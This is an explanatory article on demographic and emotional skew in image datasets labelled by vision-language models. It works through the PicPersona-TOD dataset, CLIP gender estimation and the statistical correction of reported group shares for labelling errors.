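# Demographic and emotional skew in image datasets labelled by vision-language models, and its effect on downstream fairness

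## What it means to label user photographs with a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and either answers in text or scores how well the two match. Developers use VLMs to label photographs that users have uploaded of people. For each photograph, the model returns attribute labels, which are values for attributes such as the person's gender, age group, race, formality of dress or emotion. Across many photographs, the labels form a distribution, such as the numbers of women and men, people under thirty, or smiles. Developers use these labels to build, filter and describe datasets, and train other systems on them. The distribution can be skewed by who appears in the photographs, how the photographs were chosen, or the model making more errors on some people than on others.

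### From a photograph to a recorded label

A user might upload a photograph to a shopping app of someone about fifty with cropped grey hair, in a dark blazer over a T-shirt, half smiling on a station platform. The developer wants four labels for the photograph: gender, age group, formality and emotion.

A language model works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token (a word or part of a word), so a photograph must first be converted into such a sequence. Usually, an image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and mixes information between the vectors so that each one also reflects its surroundings, as Vo (2026) explains in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers for Gemma 3, an open-weight VLM from Google. Its encoder divides an image of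 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging over neighbours reduces these to 256 image tokens, and a final projection gives them the same length as the vectors for words. They then go into the prompt alongside the text.

Each of the 256 tokens covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. If our traveller stands at the far end of the platform, the face may fill about one of these squares, and nearly everything else the model can use is clothing and background. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes newer models with an adjustable limit of 70 to 1,120 image tokens, and one model that has no separate image encoder.

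The text part of the prompt usually states the task, lists the permitted answers and specifies the output format. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) listed the valid values for gender, asked for age as a whole number, and required the reply in JSON, a text format that software can read. *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (Zhu and Gligorić, 2026) used a similar prompt to label the sentiment of characters in video clips, with "positive", "negative" and "neutral" as the only choices. For the station photograph, the gender list might be "female", "male" and "unclear".

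The language model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the prompt. A developer who has access to the scores can keep only those of the permitted answers and turn them into probabilities. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for text classification, gives the rule, which works the same way when the prompt contains an image:

p(answer k) = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all permitted answers

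If the scores are 2.4 for "male", 2.0 for "female" and 1.1 for "unclear", the probabilities are about 51%, 35% and 14%, and the dataset records "male". Unless the developer also stores the probabilities, this label looks the same as one with a probability of 99%. Some answers take more than one token or can be worded in several ways. *Visual Language Models as Zero-Shot Deepfake Detectors* (2025) handles these by scoring whole answer strings, and mentions that the same method could label gender and coarse age.

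The way a developer picks an answer from the model's probabilities can change the demographics a dataset records. Elobaid always took the most probable token. Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, sampled at random according to the probabilities, partly to avoid getting the same class every time when several were plausible. If a thousand photographs all produced the scores above, taking the most probable token would label all of them as men, while random sampling would label about 515 as men, 345 as women and 140 as unclear.

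A model may abstain, either by refusing or by giving a reply with no usable answer, and developers handle abstentions in different ways. Elobaid counted refusals as errors, while Hrynenko and colleagues used a second prompt to convert each free-text reply into "present", "absent" or "NONE". Models also sometimes give a label where there should be none. Hrynenko and colleagues had three VLMs judge whether a person's gender was visible in an image, then checked 50 images where all three had answered yes and the human annotator no. The VLMs were right about 18% of these images. Their mistakes included images of statues, drawings, dolls, and real people whose gender was impossible to tell.

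The list of permitted answers can create a skew by itself. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated images of faceless figures at work in 15 occupations and showed them to four VLMs. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When allowed to answer only "male" or "female", the four models labelled 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women. In the worked example, removing "unclear" from the list would likewise leave "male" with 60% and "female" with 40%, without any new evidence.

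### CLIP and specialised face classifiers

Another family of VLMs matches images to text instead of generating an answer. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced one such model, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption get embeddings (vectors) that point in nearly the same direction. To label a photograph, the developer writes a short text for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a woman", and records the label whose text embedding is closest to the image's. Because one text is always closest, CLIP always assigns a label, and it can return "unclear" only if the developer has written a text for that.

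With two labels, the method subtracts an image's similarity to the female text from its similarity to the male text and labels the image "male" if the result is above zero. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, tested this on 11,299 frontal photographs from Flickr, and the best of three CLIP versions labelled 95.5% correctly. When they cropped the images to the eyes, the same model still labelled 98.8% of men correctly but only 54.9% of women, because many women's scores were now above zero. Moving the cut-off changed these figures to 82.5% for men and 87.6% for women, which shows that the embeddings still carried much of the information needed. However, finding a better cut-off required labelled images, which a developer who labels automatically may not have.

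Specialised face classifiers predate VLMs. Engineers train them on faces already labelled for one attribute, and the classes stay fixed afterwards. On full faces, these classifiers remain slightly ahead of VLMs. The best published result that Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues list for the same photo collection is 97.6%, though the studies did not all use the same images. The attraction of a VLM is that new attributes are easy to add. Labelling formality of dress takes one more line in a prompt, whereas a classifier would need a new labelled training set.

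Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) combined these approaches in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They had three VLMs label people in a sample of web images as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear", then trained a classifier, mostly on the cases where all three agreed, to label the rest.

### Why developers automate, and what they use the labels for

The obvious reason to label photographs with a vision-language model (VLM) is that it costs less than human labelling. Lu and Zhong (2024), in *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, estimated that 40 labels on each of 1,000 celebrity photographs cost about $4 with a VLM and $530 to $2,420 with commercial human labelling services. *ACT as Human* (2025) puts the cost of labelling a simple image at 8 cents for a human and about 0.2 cents for GPT-4o. The cost also depends on the model. In *Zero-Shot Product Attribute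 Labeling with Vision-Language Models* (2026), labelling 5,000 clothing images cost from $2.91 to $131.22.

Human labelling is unrealistic at web scale. Girrbach and colleagues labelled almost 200 million people, and at 8 cents per label, one human label for each person would cost about 16 million dollars. Photographs collected from the web or uploaded by users rarely come with information about how the people in them would describe themselves, so developers usually can't use self-descriptions instead.

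Developers use the labels in three main ways. They select data, for instance by dropping images or balancing the number of women and men. They train classifiers on the labels, or systems that adapt to the person in the picture, as with PicPersona-TOD, a dataset of dialogues paired with user photographs. They also describe or audit a dataset by counting who is in it. Girrbach and colleagues used labels in all three ways in one project.

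The effect of a wrong label depends on how the label is used. A filter drops or keeps the wrong person, a model trained on the labels learns the mistake, and an audit produces a false total. Good average accuracy does not guarantee that an audit's conclusions are correct. Zhu and Gligorić compared ways of labelling 900 clips from the sitcom *Friends*. The most accurate method used only the transcripts and was right 61% of the time. By the human labels, main characters were more likely than supporting ones to express negative sentiment. The most accurate machine labels gave the opposite result, and it was statistically significant.

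### What could count as a right answer

A VLM's label records a perceived attribute, which is what an observer infers from a person's appearance, rather than a self-reported one, which is what the person says. The reference labels that researchers use to score a VLM may be of either kind. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* that unless the people in a dataset disclose their own gender, the annotators' biases inevitably enter the labels. A high score against human annotators' labels may therefore mean only that the VLM shares their assumptions.

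A person's perceived gender can differ completely from their gender identity. Someone may identify as non-binary, for example, in which case a(binary) list of labels has no correct entry for their identity. Girrbach and colleagues describe their gender labels as perceived, and found that their classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. An auditor who wants to know how a system treats people who look like women needs perceived gender labels, but would be wrong to read them as gender identity.

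Age is the easiest case in principle, because a person's birth date and the date of the photograph determine it. A face shows age only roughly, so Elobaid accepted any answer within five years. "Young" is harder to label, since viewers can know a person's exact age and still disagree about whether the word applies.

Emotion is an internal state. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) defines facial expression recognition as sorting photographs by the emotion people "appear to express", which is a more modest aim than finding out what they feel. The difference is clear in the *Friends* clips, where the people are actors and the reference label is a majority vote of three annotators about a character's emotion.

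Formality is a matter of convention, with no underlying fact to check. We can verify that our traveller wears a tie, but whether a blazer over a T-shirt counts as formal depends on local custom and on the occasion, such as a client meeting or a wedding. The best available reference label is the one agreed on by viewers who share a convention. Lu and Zhong's figures suggest how much agreement depends on the type of attribute. Out of 1,000 photographs, the VLM matched the original human label on 986 for "male", 950 for "wearing necktie", 881 for "smiling", 871 for "young" and 591 for "attractive". The 409 mismatches for "attractive" can hardly be counted as mistakes, because no fact determines whether someone is attractive.

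### Where skew comes from and what it looks like

Sampling skew is an imbalance that comes from which images someone collected or kept. If half of the shopping app's customers are over fifty but mostly the younger ones upload pictures, the labels will show mostly younger people even if every label is correct.

Labelling error is a difference between the VLM's label and the reference label, and it distorts the distribution when its rate or direction differs between groups. In the eye-crop test, about 47% of the photographs show men. The VLM labelled nearly all men correctly but labelled 45% of women as men, so a count of its labels would put the share of men at about 71%.

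Dominguez-Catena and colleagues distinguish two forms of bias in a finished dataset. Representational bias means that some groups make up a much larger or smaller share of the data than of a stated comparison population; *Biased Heritage* (2025) gives the example of expression datasets in which people in their twenties predominate. Stereotypical bias means that a group and another label occur together more or less often than they would if the two were unrelated, as when women are over-represented among the happy faces and men among the angry ones. A dataset can have stereotypical bias without representational bias. For example, a dataset of 500 women and 500 men has even totals, but 400 of its 500 happy faces may be women's.

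The same skew can have different causes. An excess of women labelled "happy" could arise because the women in the photographs smiled more, because the collectors searched for smiling women, or because the VLM labels the same half smile "happy" on a woman and "neutral" on a man. Telling these causes apart requires reference labels or a controlled experiment.

### When skew becomes unfairness

A downstream system is any model that developers train, filter or evaluate with the labelled data. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues note that most formal definitions of fairness apply to the trained model, not to the dataset. Three senses of downstream fairness matter here.

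Equal error rates is the strictest fairness criterion. Lee and colleagues give the standard version, equalised odds, which requires the system to give a positive answer equally often in every group among people with the same true outcome. A system that flags angry customers must catch the same share of angry women as of angry men, and wrongly flag the same share of calm women as of calm men. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only that it catch the same share of angry people in each group. Demographic parity would require the system to flag the same share of each group whatever their actual moods, and Lee and colleagues object that this can force wrong decisions.

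For the many systems that make no yes-or-no decision, the more natural test is equal quality of service, which means that the product works as well for one group as for another. Elobaid measures this as the spread of accuracy across groups. A shopping assistant would meet this test if its advice were as useful to older users as to younger ones.

Avoiding stereotypes is a separate requirement from equal accuracy. An image-captioning system could recognise objects equally well in everyone's photographs and still write "she" for every nurse whose face is hidden.

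An uneven distribution is not unfair in itself, and whether it causes harm depends on how the data is used. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite labour statistics showing that women make up about 87% of nurses in the United States. A photo collection of American nurses with that share of women would reflect the profession accurately, though not the general population. It would be suitable for describing the workforce, but it might include too few men to train a system that also has to work for male nurses. JAFFE, an expression dataset that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues include in their review, contains only Japanese women, by design. This is appropriate for a study of Japanese women's expressions, but it becomes a serious defect if a developer trains a general emotion recogniser on JAFFE alone.

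## Datasets of user images labelled this way, and what their authors report

PicPersona-TOD is a dataset of 18,148 conversations in which a user books a restaurant, hotel or taxi, or asks for a similar service. Each conversation is paired with a photograph that represents the user. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) presented it as the first dataset of task-oriented dialogue (conversation aimed at completing a request) that takes the user's persona from an image. GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI, labelled the photographs and rewrote the conversations. *PicPersona-TOD* includes the label distribution and many of the prompts, so readers can trace a skew from the photographs to the behaviour of a trained system.

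### Building PicPersona-TOD

The photographs in PicPersona-TOD come from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of 70,000 face images that researchers at the chip company NVIDIA made for work on image generators. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) say they downloaded openly licensed photographs from Flickr, cropped them around the face, pruned them with automatic filters and paid crowdworkers to remove statues, paintings and photos of photos. They warn that the images inherit "all the biases of that website". The "users" in PicPersona-TOD are therefore people in Flickr photographs who never talked to a booking system. According to Harvey (2023), in *FFHQ Dataset*, nobody asked them or the photographers for explicit consent. On its *ffhq dataset* page, NVIDIA also tells developers not to use the images for facial recognition.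 Lee and colleagues' system uses a person's appearance and doesn't need to identify anyone, but they propose deploying it in kiosks and robots with "facial recognition technology".

Lee and colleagues wanted images of one person, centred and close enough to show the face and clothing clearly. They excluded toddlers, who are too young to make bookings. GPT-4o then estimated each person's age, gender and formality. The appendix doesn't include the prompt for these labels, so readers can't tell whether the model was allowed to answer "unclear".

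It does print the emotion prompt, which limits the model to one word for "the image's sentiment": negative, neutral or positive, with no option to abstain. Read literally, this wording refers to the whole picture, so a sunny beach could count towards "positive" whatever the person's face shows.

The conversations come from two older text collections, MultiWOZ 2.2 and SGD, which don't record the speakers' age or gender. Emotion was the only attribute that could be estimated for both a photograph and a conversation. The conversations were labelled with a sentiment classifier built for tweets, and each was paired with a photograph only if both had the same label.

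GPT-4o next wrote a first impression of each person. It was instructed to write one sentence about age, gender, emotion, outfit and "overall vibe", starting with "The person in the image appears to be". For the traveller on the station platform, the sentence might continue "a relaxed man in his fifties, dressed smartly but casually".

The model then rewrote both speakers' turns. It was instructed to match the user's turns to the tone, age, gender, emotion and formality of the person in the photograph. For the system's replies, it received the photograph, the first impression and the user's rewritten turn. The opening reply was meant to mention something about the user's appearance, as in "Nice hat!". If the user did not seem to be in a good mood, or the setting was formal, the model was instructed to leave appearance out, and the prompt included a plain greeting as a suggestion. When the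 system recommended a place, the prompt included online reviews and an instruction to mention any connection to the user's age, emotion, gender or style.

Lee and colleagues finished with four filters. Two of them compare embeddings of each original reply, E(s), with embeddings of its rewritten version, E(s′). Averaged over the T turns of a conversation, the formulas are:

strength = (1/T) × sum of distance between E(s′) and E(s)

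direction = (1/T) × sum of (E(s′) − E(s))

Within each labelled class, such as "senior", the authors dropped conversations with unusually low strength (1.49% of the data) and conversations whose direction was unusually far from the class average (1.98%). A language model then checked whether the rewritten turns still matched the original requests, which removed 2.37%, and whether the conversation sounded natural, which removed 4.39%. After all four filters, 92.59% of the conversations remained.

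### The reported shares

Lee and colleagues give these shares for the finished dataset:

| Attribute | Reported shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 35.82% female, 47.71% male | 83.53% |
| Age | 74.24% adult, 19.66% child, 6.68% senior | 100.58% |
| Formality | 86.54% casual, 13.46% formal | 100.00% |
| Emotion | 50.92% positive, 52.44% neutral, 0.55% negative | 103.91% |

Only the formality percentages add up to 100%. The gender percentages leave 16.47% unaccounted for, or about 2,990 conversations if the percentages refer to conversations. The most likely reason seems to be that GPT-4o abstained, though answers lost in processing would leave the same gap. The paper describes the male share as "slightly larger", but the dataset has a third more people labelled male than female. If everyone in the missing 16.47% were a woman, women would outnumber men and make up 52.29% of the dataset.

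Rounding can't explain the totals above 100%, since it could add at most 0.015 percentage points to the sum of three figures with two decimals. Perhaps some photographs received two labels, or one figure was based on photographs and another on conversations, or there is a misprint. The emotion figures exceed 100% by 3.91 points, which is seven times the share labelled negative.

The paper concludes that these results show "diverse demographic representation". That is hard to assess, because it doesn't name a population to compare the dataset with. Every category includes at least some people, but only about 100 conversations (0.55%) are labelled negative, so a model trained on this data has essentially two emotions to learn from. If emotion were unrelated to age and gender, about seven of the negative conversations would show a senior, and two or three of those seven would show a woman.

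The authors also give totals for each attribute separately and don't say, for instance, what share of the women are labelled positive, so stereotypical bias can't be seen. They report nothing on race or skin tone, although *Generative Adversarial Registration for Improved Conditional Deformable Templates* (2021) points out that FFHQ is skewed towards lighter skin.

PicPersona-TOD has more men than women, while FFHQ as a whole has more women. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (Perera and Patel, 2023) uses another set of labels for FFHQ's 70,000 images and reports 55.3% female and 44.7% male. PicPersona-TOD also has a larger share of children, at 19.66% even after excluding toddlers. In Harvey's age counts from a dataset derived from FFHQ, under-18s make up about 18% of people with every baby included, and about 9% without the under-sixes. Seniors make up 6.68% of PicPersona-TOD,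 compared with roughly 4.5% for people over sixty in Harvey's counts without the under-sixes.

None of this proves that GPT-4o was wrong, because FFHQ came without labels and the other figures are estimates too. "Child" may also have covered older teenagers, and the pairing step could have changed who was in the dataset. Lee and colleagues could easily have checked the labels against FFHQ-Aging, an annotated version of the collection. It has gender labels and, as *TimeMachine* (2025) describes, age groups from crowdworkers for all 70,000 images. Lee and colleagues report no such comparison, which would also let them correct the reported shares with the methods in the next section.

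*High Resolution Face Age Editing* (2020) noted that FFHQ has many more young faces than old ones, and evened out the ages, partly with synthetic faces, before training its model.

### How pairing and filtering could add to the skew

Lee and colleagues did not measure whether pairing by emotion changed the mix of people, but it probably did. Pairing makes the emotions in the photographs follow the emotions in the conversations. If the photographs are otherwise picked at random, the share of any group g in the finished dataset is:

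share of g = sum over emotions of (share of conversations with that emotion) × (share of g among photographs with that emotion)

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 photographs, 550 show women and 450 show men. The VLM labels 440 of the women and 270 of the men positive, and everyone else neutral. Women then make up 62% of the positive photographs but only 38% of the neutral ones. If the photographs are paired by emotion with conversations that are half positive and half neutral, the resulting dataset will be 50% women, down from 55% in the pool, although nobody selected by gender. This shift occurs whether the emotion labels are right or wrong, so errors in labelling emotion can change the dataset's gender balance.

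Pairing may also explain why the negative share is only 0.55%. People booking trains and restaurant tables rarely sound upset, so few conversations were available to pair with a frowning face. The share is therefore weak evidence of how many FFHQ faces GPT-4o labelled negative.

The class-based filters could make the conversations within a group look more alike than they were when the model wrote them. If the model wrote to one seventy-year-old in a casual style and to most others formally, the casual conversation would lie far from the average for seniors and might be dropped. But the filters could also remove some labelling mistakes. If GPT-4o labelled an adult as a child but, after seeing the photograph, still wrote replies suited to an adult, the conversation would stand out among the children's and might be dropped. If it wrote replies suited to a child instead, the conversation would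 fit in and stay.

The effect is probably small. The two style filters together removed at most 3.5% of the data, too little to account for the large imbalances in the table. The examples given are also clear failures, such as replies in medieval English or another language.

### What a wrong label would do to a user

The replies in PicPersona-TOD differ according to the label. Lee and colleagues measured reading level as the years of schooling needed to understand a reply, and politeness with software that counts politeness strategies. Replies to children had a reading level of 5.2 years and a politeness score of 10.0, compared with 6.17 years and 14.2 for adults. Formality made less difference, with politeness scores of 14.6 for formal users and 12.8 for casual ones. Lee and colleagues give no such scores for seniors, or for women and men separately, although the prompts told the model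 to take gender into account.

Simpler wording helps an eight-year-old, but a short 25-year-old whom the model mistakes for a child would also get it, in replies that score about 30% lower on politeness. These are group averages, so we can't infer from them what any one person would receive. Part of the difference may also come from the user's turns, because GPT-4o had already rewritten the "child's" turns to sound like a child.

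Because of that rewriting, what people write in the dataset nearly always matches how they look to GPT-4o. The dataset has few, if any, young-looking adults who write like adults, so a model trained on it has little chance to learn that a user's words can correct an impression based on their appearance.

The emotion label also affects the replies. GPT-4 sorted the system's replies in the test conversations into 27 emotions, and classed 44.66% as neutral when the user looked positive, against 66.69% when the user looked neutral or negative. Someone whose face looks stern at rest would probably get flatter replies and, under the greeting rule, no compliment. These figures need some caution because they are inconsistent. Caring replies make up 2.54% of replies to users who looked neutral or negative but only 0.51% overall, which is possible only if those users received at most a fifth of all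 replies. The shares of neutral replies imply that they received about three quarters.

### Judges' preferences and the trained model, Pictor

The authors hired three evaluators, who compared PicPersona-TOD with two text-only ways of personalising replies. One method mirrors the user's phrasing and the other uses the user's age and gender. Against the age-and-gender method, the judges preferred PicPersona-TOD in 67.22% of comparisons, but the result varied by group:

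| User in the photograph | Preferred PicPersona-TOD | Tie | Preferred the age-and-gender method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 52.38% | 33.33% | 14.29% |
| Adult | 68.47% | 22.52% | 9.01% |
| Child | 70.83% | 20.83% | 8.33% |
| Positive | 80.81% | 15.15% | 4.04% |
| Neutral or negative | 50.62% | 33.33% | 16.05% |

There are too few judgements about seniors to conclude that image-based personalisation works worse for older people. The percentages fit a total of exactly 180 judgements, of which only 21 concern seniors, or seven conversations with three judges each. Even if all 21 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the senior figure would run from about 32% to 72%, which includes the figure for adults. Seniors also had the best result of any age group against the phrase-mirroring method, at 90.48%.

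The gap between positive users and the rest is harder to attribute to chance. It is based on 99 and 81 judgements, and would remain statistically significant even if the three judges always agreed and each conversation counted only once. Its cause is unclear. The table merges neutral with negative users, and if the sample resembled the dataset, it probably contained no negative users. The authors also paired faces with conversations by emotion, so the conversations differed as well as the faces. The greeting rule may also be responsible, because judges valued tailored greetings for positive users, and the prompt told GPT-4o not to comment on the appearance of people who did not look in a good mood. To separate these causes, researchers would have to keep the conversation fixed and change only the face, as in the appearance-swap experiments described later.

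The same kind of hired evaluators, not the people in the photographs, rated a further 100 conversations. Their scores averaged 3.69 out of 4 for the system's personalisation and 3.76 for user satisfaction. They judged whether the user's style matched the image but were not asked to check the age, gender or emotion labels.

Lee and colleagues then trained Pictor, a model that writes personalised replies, on the dataset. Pictor is a version of the open VLM LLaVA and comes in two sizes, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At each turn it receives the photograph, the user's words, the planned action (such as recommending a hotel) and any database results. It writes an impression of the user, then a reply based on that impression. In tests on 100 conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge, the larger Pictor beat three open models in every user category. It also beat GPT-4o-mini, a smaller commercial model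 from OpenAI, except with neutral or negative users.

The weak result for neutral and negative users is worth following up because it appears in both comparisons. Further tests are needed to tell whether the labels caused it, since it comes from the same merged category and the same paired conversations. The judging is also a problem, because GPT-4 had to judge how well each reply suited the written first impression included in its prompt. If the impression describes a 25-year-old as a child, a reply suited to a child can win the comparison.

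Removing the written impression would not stop Pictor from adapting to appearance. In the larger version, adding the photograph to the input raised GPT-4's style score from 3.18 to 3.48, and then also adding the impression raised it only to 3.51. Most of the adaptation seems to come directly from the image, where developers have no written label to inspect.

### Balancing the faces or supplying the labels

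GenUser starts from a more even set of faces. In *Demographic User Modeling for Social Robotics with Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, Rahimi, Abrini and colleagues (2025) obtained 10,000 synthetic faces from the company Generated Photos and designed the collection to cover a broad range of ages, genders and ethnicities. Each face came with a file of more than ten visual attributes. GPT-4o wrote a one-paragraph user profile with demographic and emotional attributes from each image and its file.

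This avoids Flickr's sampling skew and the use of real people's photographs, but GPT-4o's descriptions can still introduce stereotypical bias. The authors show the distribution of age, gender and ethnicity in a chart but don't report how often each emotion appears in the profiles.

The GenUser experiment tested whether a model could use a profile to find the matching face among the 1,000 in the test set. CLIP, an image-text matching model, succeeded 16.1% of the time before training on GenUser and 66.8% afterwards. The scores are not broken down by group, so CLIP could have improved much more for some groups than for others. The test also treats GPT-4o's profiles as correct, so a model that learned GPT-4o's patterns, including its errors, would score better.

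In *FaceLLM*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) built the dataset FairFaceGPT from 10,954 images in FairFace, a face collection that already had age, gender and ethnicity labels. They gave GPT-4o the three labels for each image and asked it eight questions about matters such as facial structure, skin texture and expression, which produced 87,632 question-answer pairs. They then deleted the labels from the questions.

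Since GPT-4o didn't have to guess a person's age or gender, it had less opportunity to get them wrong. But its answers read as if they were based only on the image. In one example, the authors told GPT-4o that a boy was East Asian and aged three to nine, and it wrote that his features, including "almond-shaped eyes", are characteristic of that ethnicity. A model trained on such answers learns to infer ethnicity from a face and give reasons for it, although GPT-4o had been told the ethnicity.

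The expression labels have no such support. GPT-4o had to judge expression from the image, with the person's age, gender and ethnicity in the same prompt. Its labels could therefore reflect its associations with those groups as well as the face, though nobody has checked this for FairFaceGPT. The instructions also prohibited the phrase "I'm unable to analyze", which discourages the model from abstaining when a face is blurred or ambiguous. The paper doesn't report how the expressions are distributed.

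The FaceLLM paper reports a "Bias & Fairness" score for the model trained on this data. The name is misleading, because the score measures only the accuracy of age, gender and race estimation and does not compare groups. It went from 70.73% to 71.40% in the largest model, stayed at 65.20% in the middle one and fell from 42.53% to 40.67% in the smallest.

### Datasets from 2026

Several 2026 datasets of conversations with faces fix a person's attributes first, then create or choose an image to match, rather than labelling an existing image. *JAVIS* (2026) introduces 334 hours of synthetic conversation video in which each speaker's portrait matches the gender and age group in their metadata. In two of its three sources, an existing emotion label for each utterance controls the facial expression. *Conversational Human Audio-visual Talking Dialogue Generation* (2026) generates 100,000 facial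 identities from written descriptions for its CHAT-AVD-50k dataset. For *EmotionDialogCN* (2026), 119 professional actors performed conversations covering 18 emotions.

With this approach, developers don't need a VLM to guess the attributes of a finished photograph, but skew can still enter in other ways. Whoever writes the descriptions decides how many older women the dataset includes, and an image generator prompted for a senior may produce someone who looks 45, while the metadata still labels the person "senior". Acted emotions can be balanced by design, but they may look clearer than the half smiles in ordinary user photographs.

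Other recent datasets use photographs without requiring a model to infer much from them. *Omni-Persona* (2026) uses the photograph to identify which of four people a question is about, and takes details such as job and hobbies from text. In *I know you are different! Towards Persona Driven Knowledge-infused Dialogue Assistant*, Agrahari, Mahato and colleagues present HiVisTask, a Hindi-English dataset of task-oriented dialogue with images, and a method that builds the user's persona from the conversation. Such a system would be less likely to misjudge a user whose appearance is misleading.

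Some face datasets report their own demographic imbalances. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a set of 16,256 annotated images for testing fairness, reports a split of 45% female and 55% male, and an over-representation of White people inherited from its source. *AI-Face* (2024), a large collection of real and generated faces, reports that the three lightest skin tones on its scale make up only 0.97% of the data. Three people also labelled a sample of its images, and their majority vote served as the reference label.

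Part of that check used 1,000 images whose AI-Face labels differed from those in two older datasets. AI-Face's labels matched the human vote far more often than those of one older dataset, by about 79 percentage points on gender. A large gap is expected on images chosen this way, because with only two gender labels, one dataset must be wrong whenever the other is right. The result is good evidence that AI-Face is usually right when the datasets' gender labels differ, but it doesn't show how often its labels are right on ordinary images.

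## How labelling errors change the counts

PicPersona-TOD reports that 6.68% of its users are seniors. The true share may be higher or lower, depending on how many seniors GPT-4o missed and how many younger people it labelled as seniors. Anyone who knows these two error rates can calculate the true share from the reported one. By the same arithmetic, labelling errors can make women look happier than men when they aren't, or hide that a system works worse for one group.

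### From true shares to reported shares

A confusion matrix lists, for each true group, what percentage of its members get each label. Suppose a photo collection consists of 20% children, 70% adults and 10% seniors, and a VLM labels them at these invented rates:

| True group | Labelled "child" | Labelled "adult" | Labelled "senior" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children (20%) | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Adults (70%) | 2% | 97% | 1% |
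| Seniors (10%) | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Share the dataset reports | 19.2% | 75.9% | 4.9% |

A label's reported share is the sum of the figures in its column, each multiplied by the true share of its group. Seniors make up 10% of the people in the dataset. The VLM recognises 40% of them and labels the rest as adults, and it labels 1% of everyone else as seniors. The reported share of seniors is therefore 10% × 40% + 90% × 1% = 4.9%, about half the true share, although the VLM labels nearly 90% of all people correctly.

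With only two groups, seniors and everyone else, the rule is:

reported share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

The hit rate (or sensitivity) is the share of actual seniors the VLM labels as seniors, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-seniors it labels as seniors.

An uncorrected count can also be too high. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows that, for given error rates, counting labels gives the correct share at only one true share. That share is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, which here is 1% / (1% + 60%), or about 1.6%. On a student app where 0.5% of users are seniors, the same VLM would label 1.2% as seniors. On a cruise company's site with many senior users, it would label far too few.

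### Working back to the true share

Rogan and Gladen worked out the correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It solves the rule above for the true share:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (4.9% − 1%) / (40% − 1%) = 10%, which is the share we started with. With three or more groups, the equivalent step is to multiply the reported shares by the inverse of the confusion matrix.

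If GPT-4o had the error rates in the example, PicPersona-TOD's 6.68% share of seniors would correspond to a true share of 14.6%. If it recognised 80% of seniors and mislabelled 3% of everyone else as seniors, the true share would be 4.8%. Both sets of error rates are guesses, but they show that the true share cannot be determined from the 6.68% alone.

The correction makes the result less precise, because the error rates are estimates too. Suppose a developer labels 10,000 photographs and estimates the error rates from reference labels for 100 seniors and 400 other people. The variance formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6.5% to 13.5% for the corrected share. The interval for the uncorrected 4.9% is narrower, 4.5% to 5.3%, but doesn't contain the true value.

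A small validation sample can make the correction nearly useless. Edwards and colleagues illustrate the method with 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve of them (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty is because the study that measured the test's false positives included only 32 people without HIV.

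### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the VLM makes errors at the same rate within each true group in the validation data and in the new dataset. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) sets out this condition, which allows the sizes of the groups to change but not the mix of images within each group. The condition is easy to violate. "Seniors" could be mostly 62 in one collection and mostly 85 in another, and a VLM will probably recognise more of the 85-year-olds. If a developer measures a hit rate of 60% on studio portraits and applies it to snapshots where the real hit rate is 40%, the corrected share is 6.6% when the true share is 10%.

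*Fisher consistency* also suggests that, if the condition holds, correcting the labels of two different models should give about the same answer, so a large difference is a reason to doubt the condition. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the same photographs may be hard for both VLMs to label. Checking a random sample of the dataset itself is safer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), on AI labels for harmful posts, explains that error rates measured on a convenience sample can make the correction wrong when some kinds of item are harder to label than others.

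The correction also becomes unreliable when the hit rate is close to the false-alarm rate, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Suppose the VLM recognises only 5% of seniors and labels 1% of everyone else as seniors. In a collection with 10% seniors, it would label 1.4% of people as seniors. If the developer estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.5%, the corrected share would be 20%, and at 1.5% it would be −2.9%, which is impossible. Under prediction collapse, where the VLM labels everyone "adult", the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for seniors are both zero, so the reported share is zero whatever the true share is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no defects in one test of an AI agent, and concludes that such a zero puts no limit on the true rate unless humans check some of the cases.

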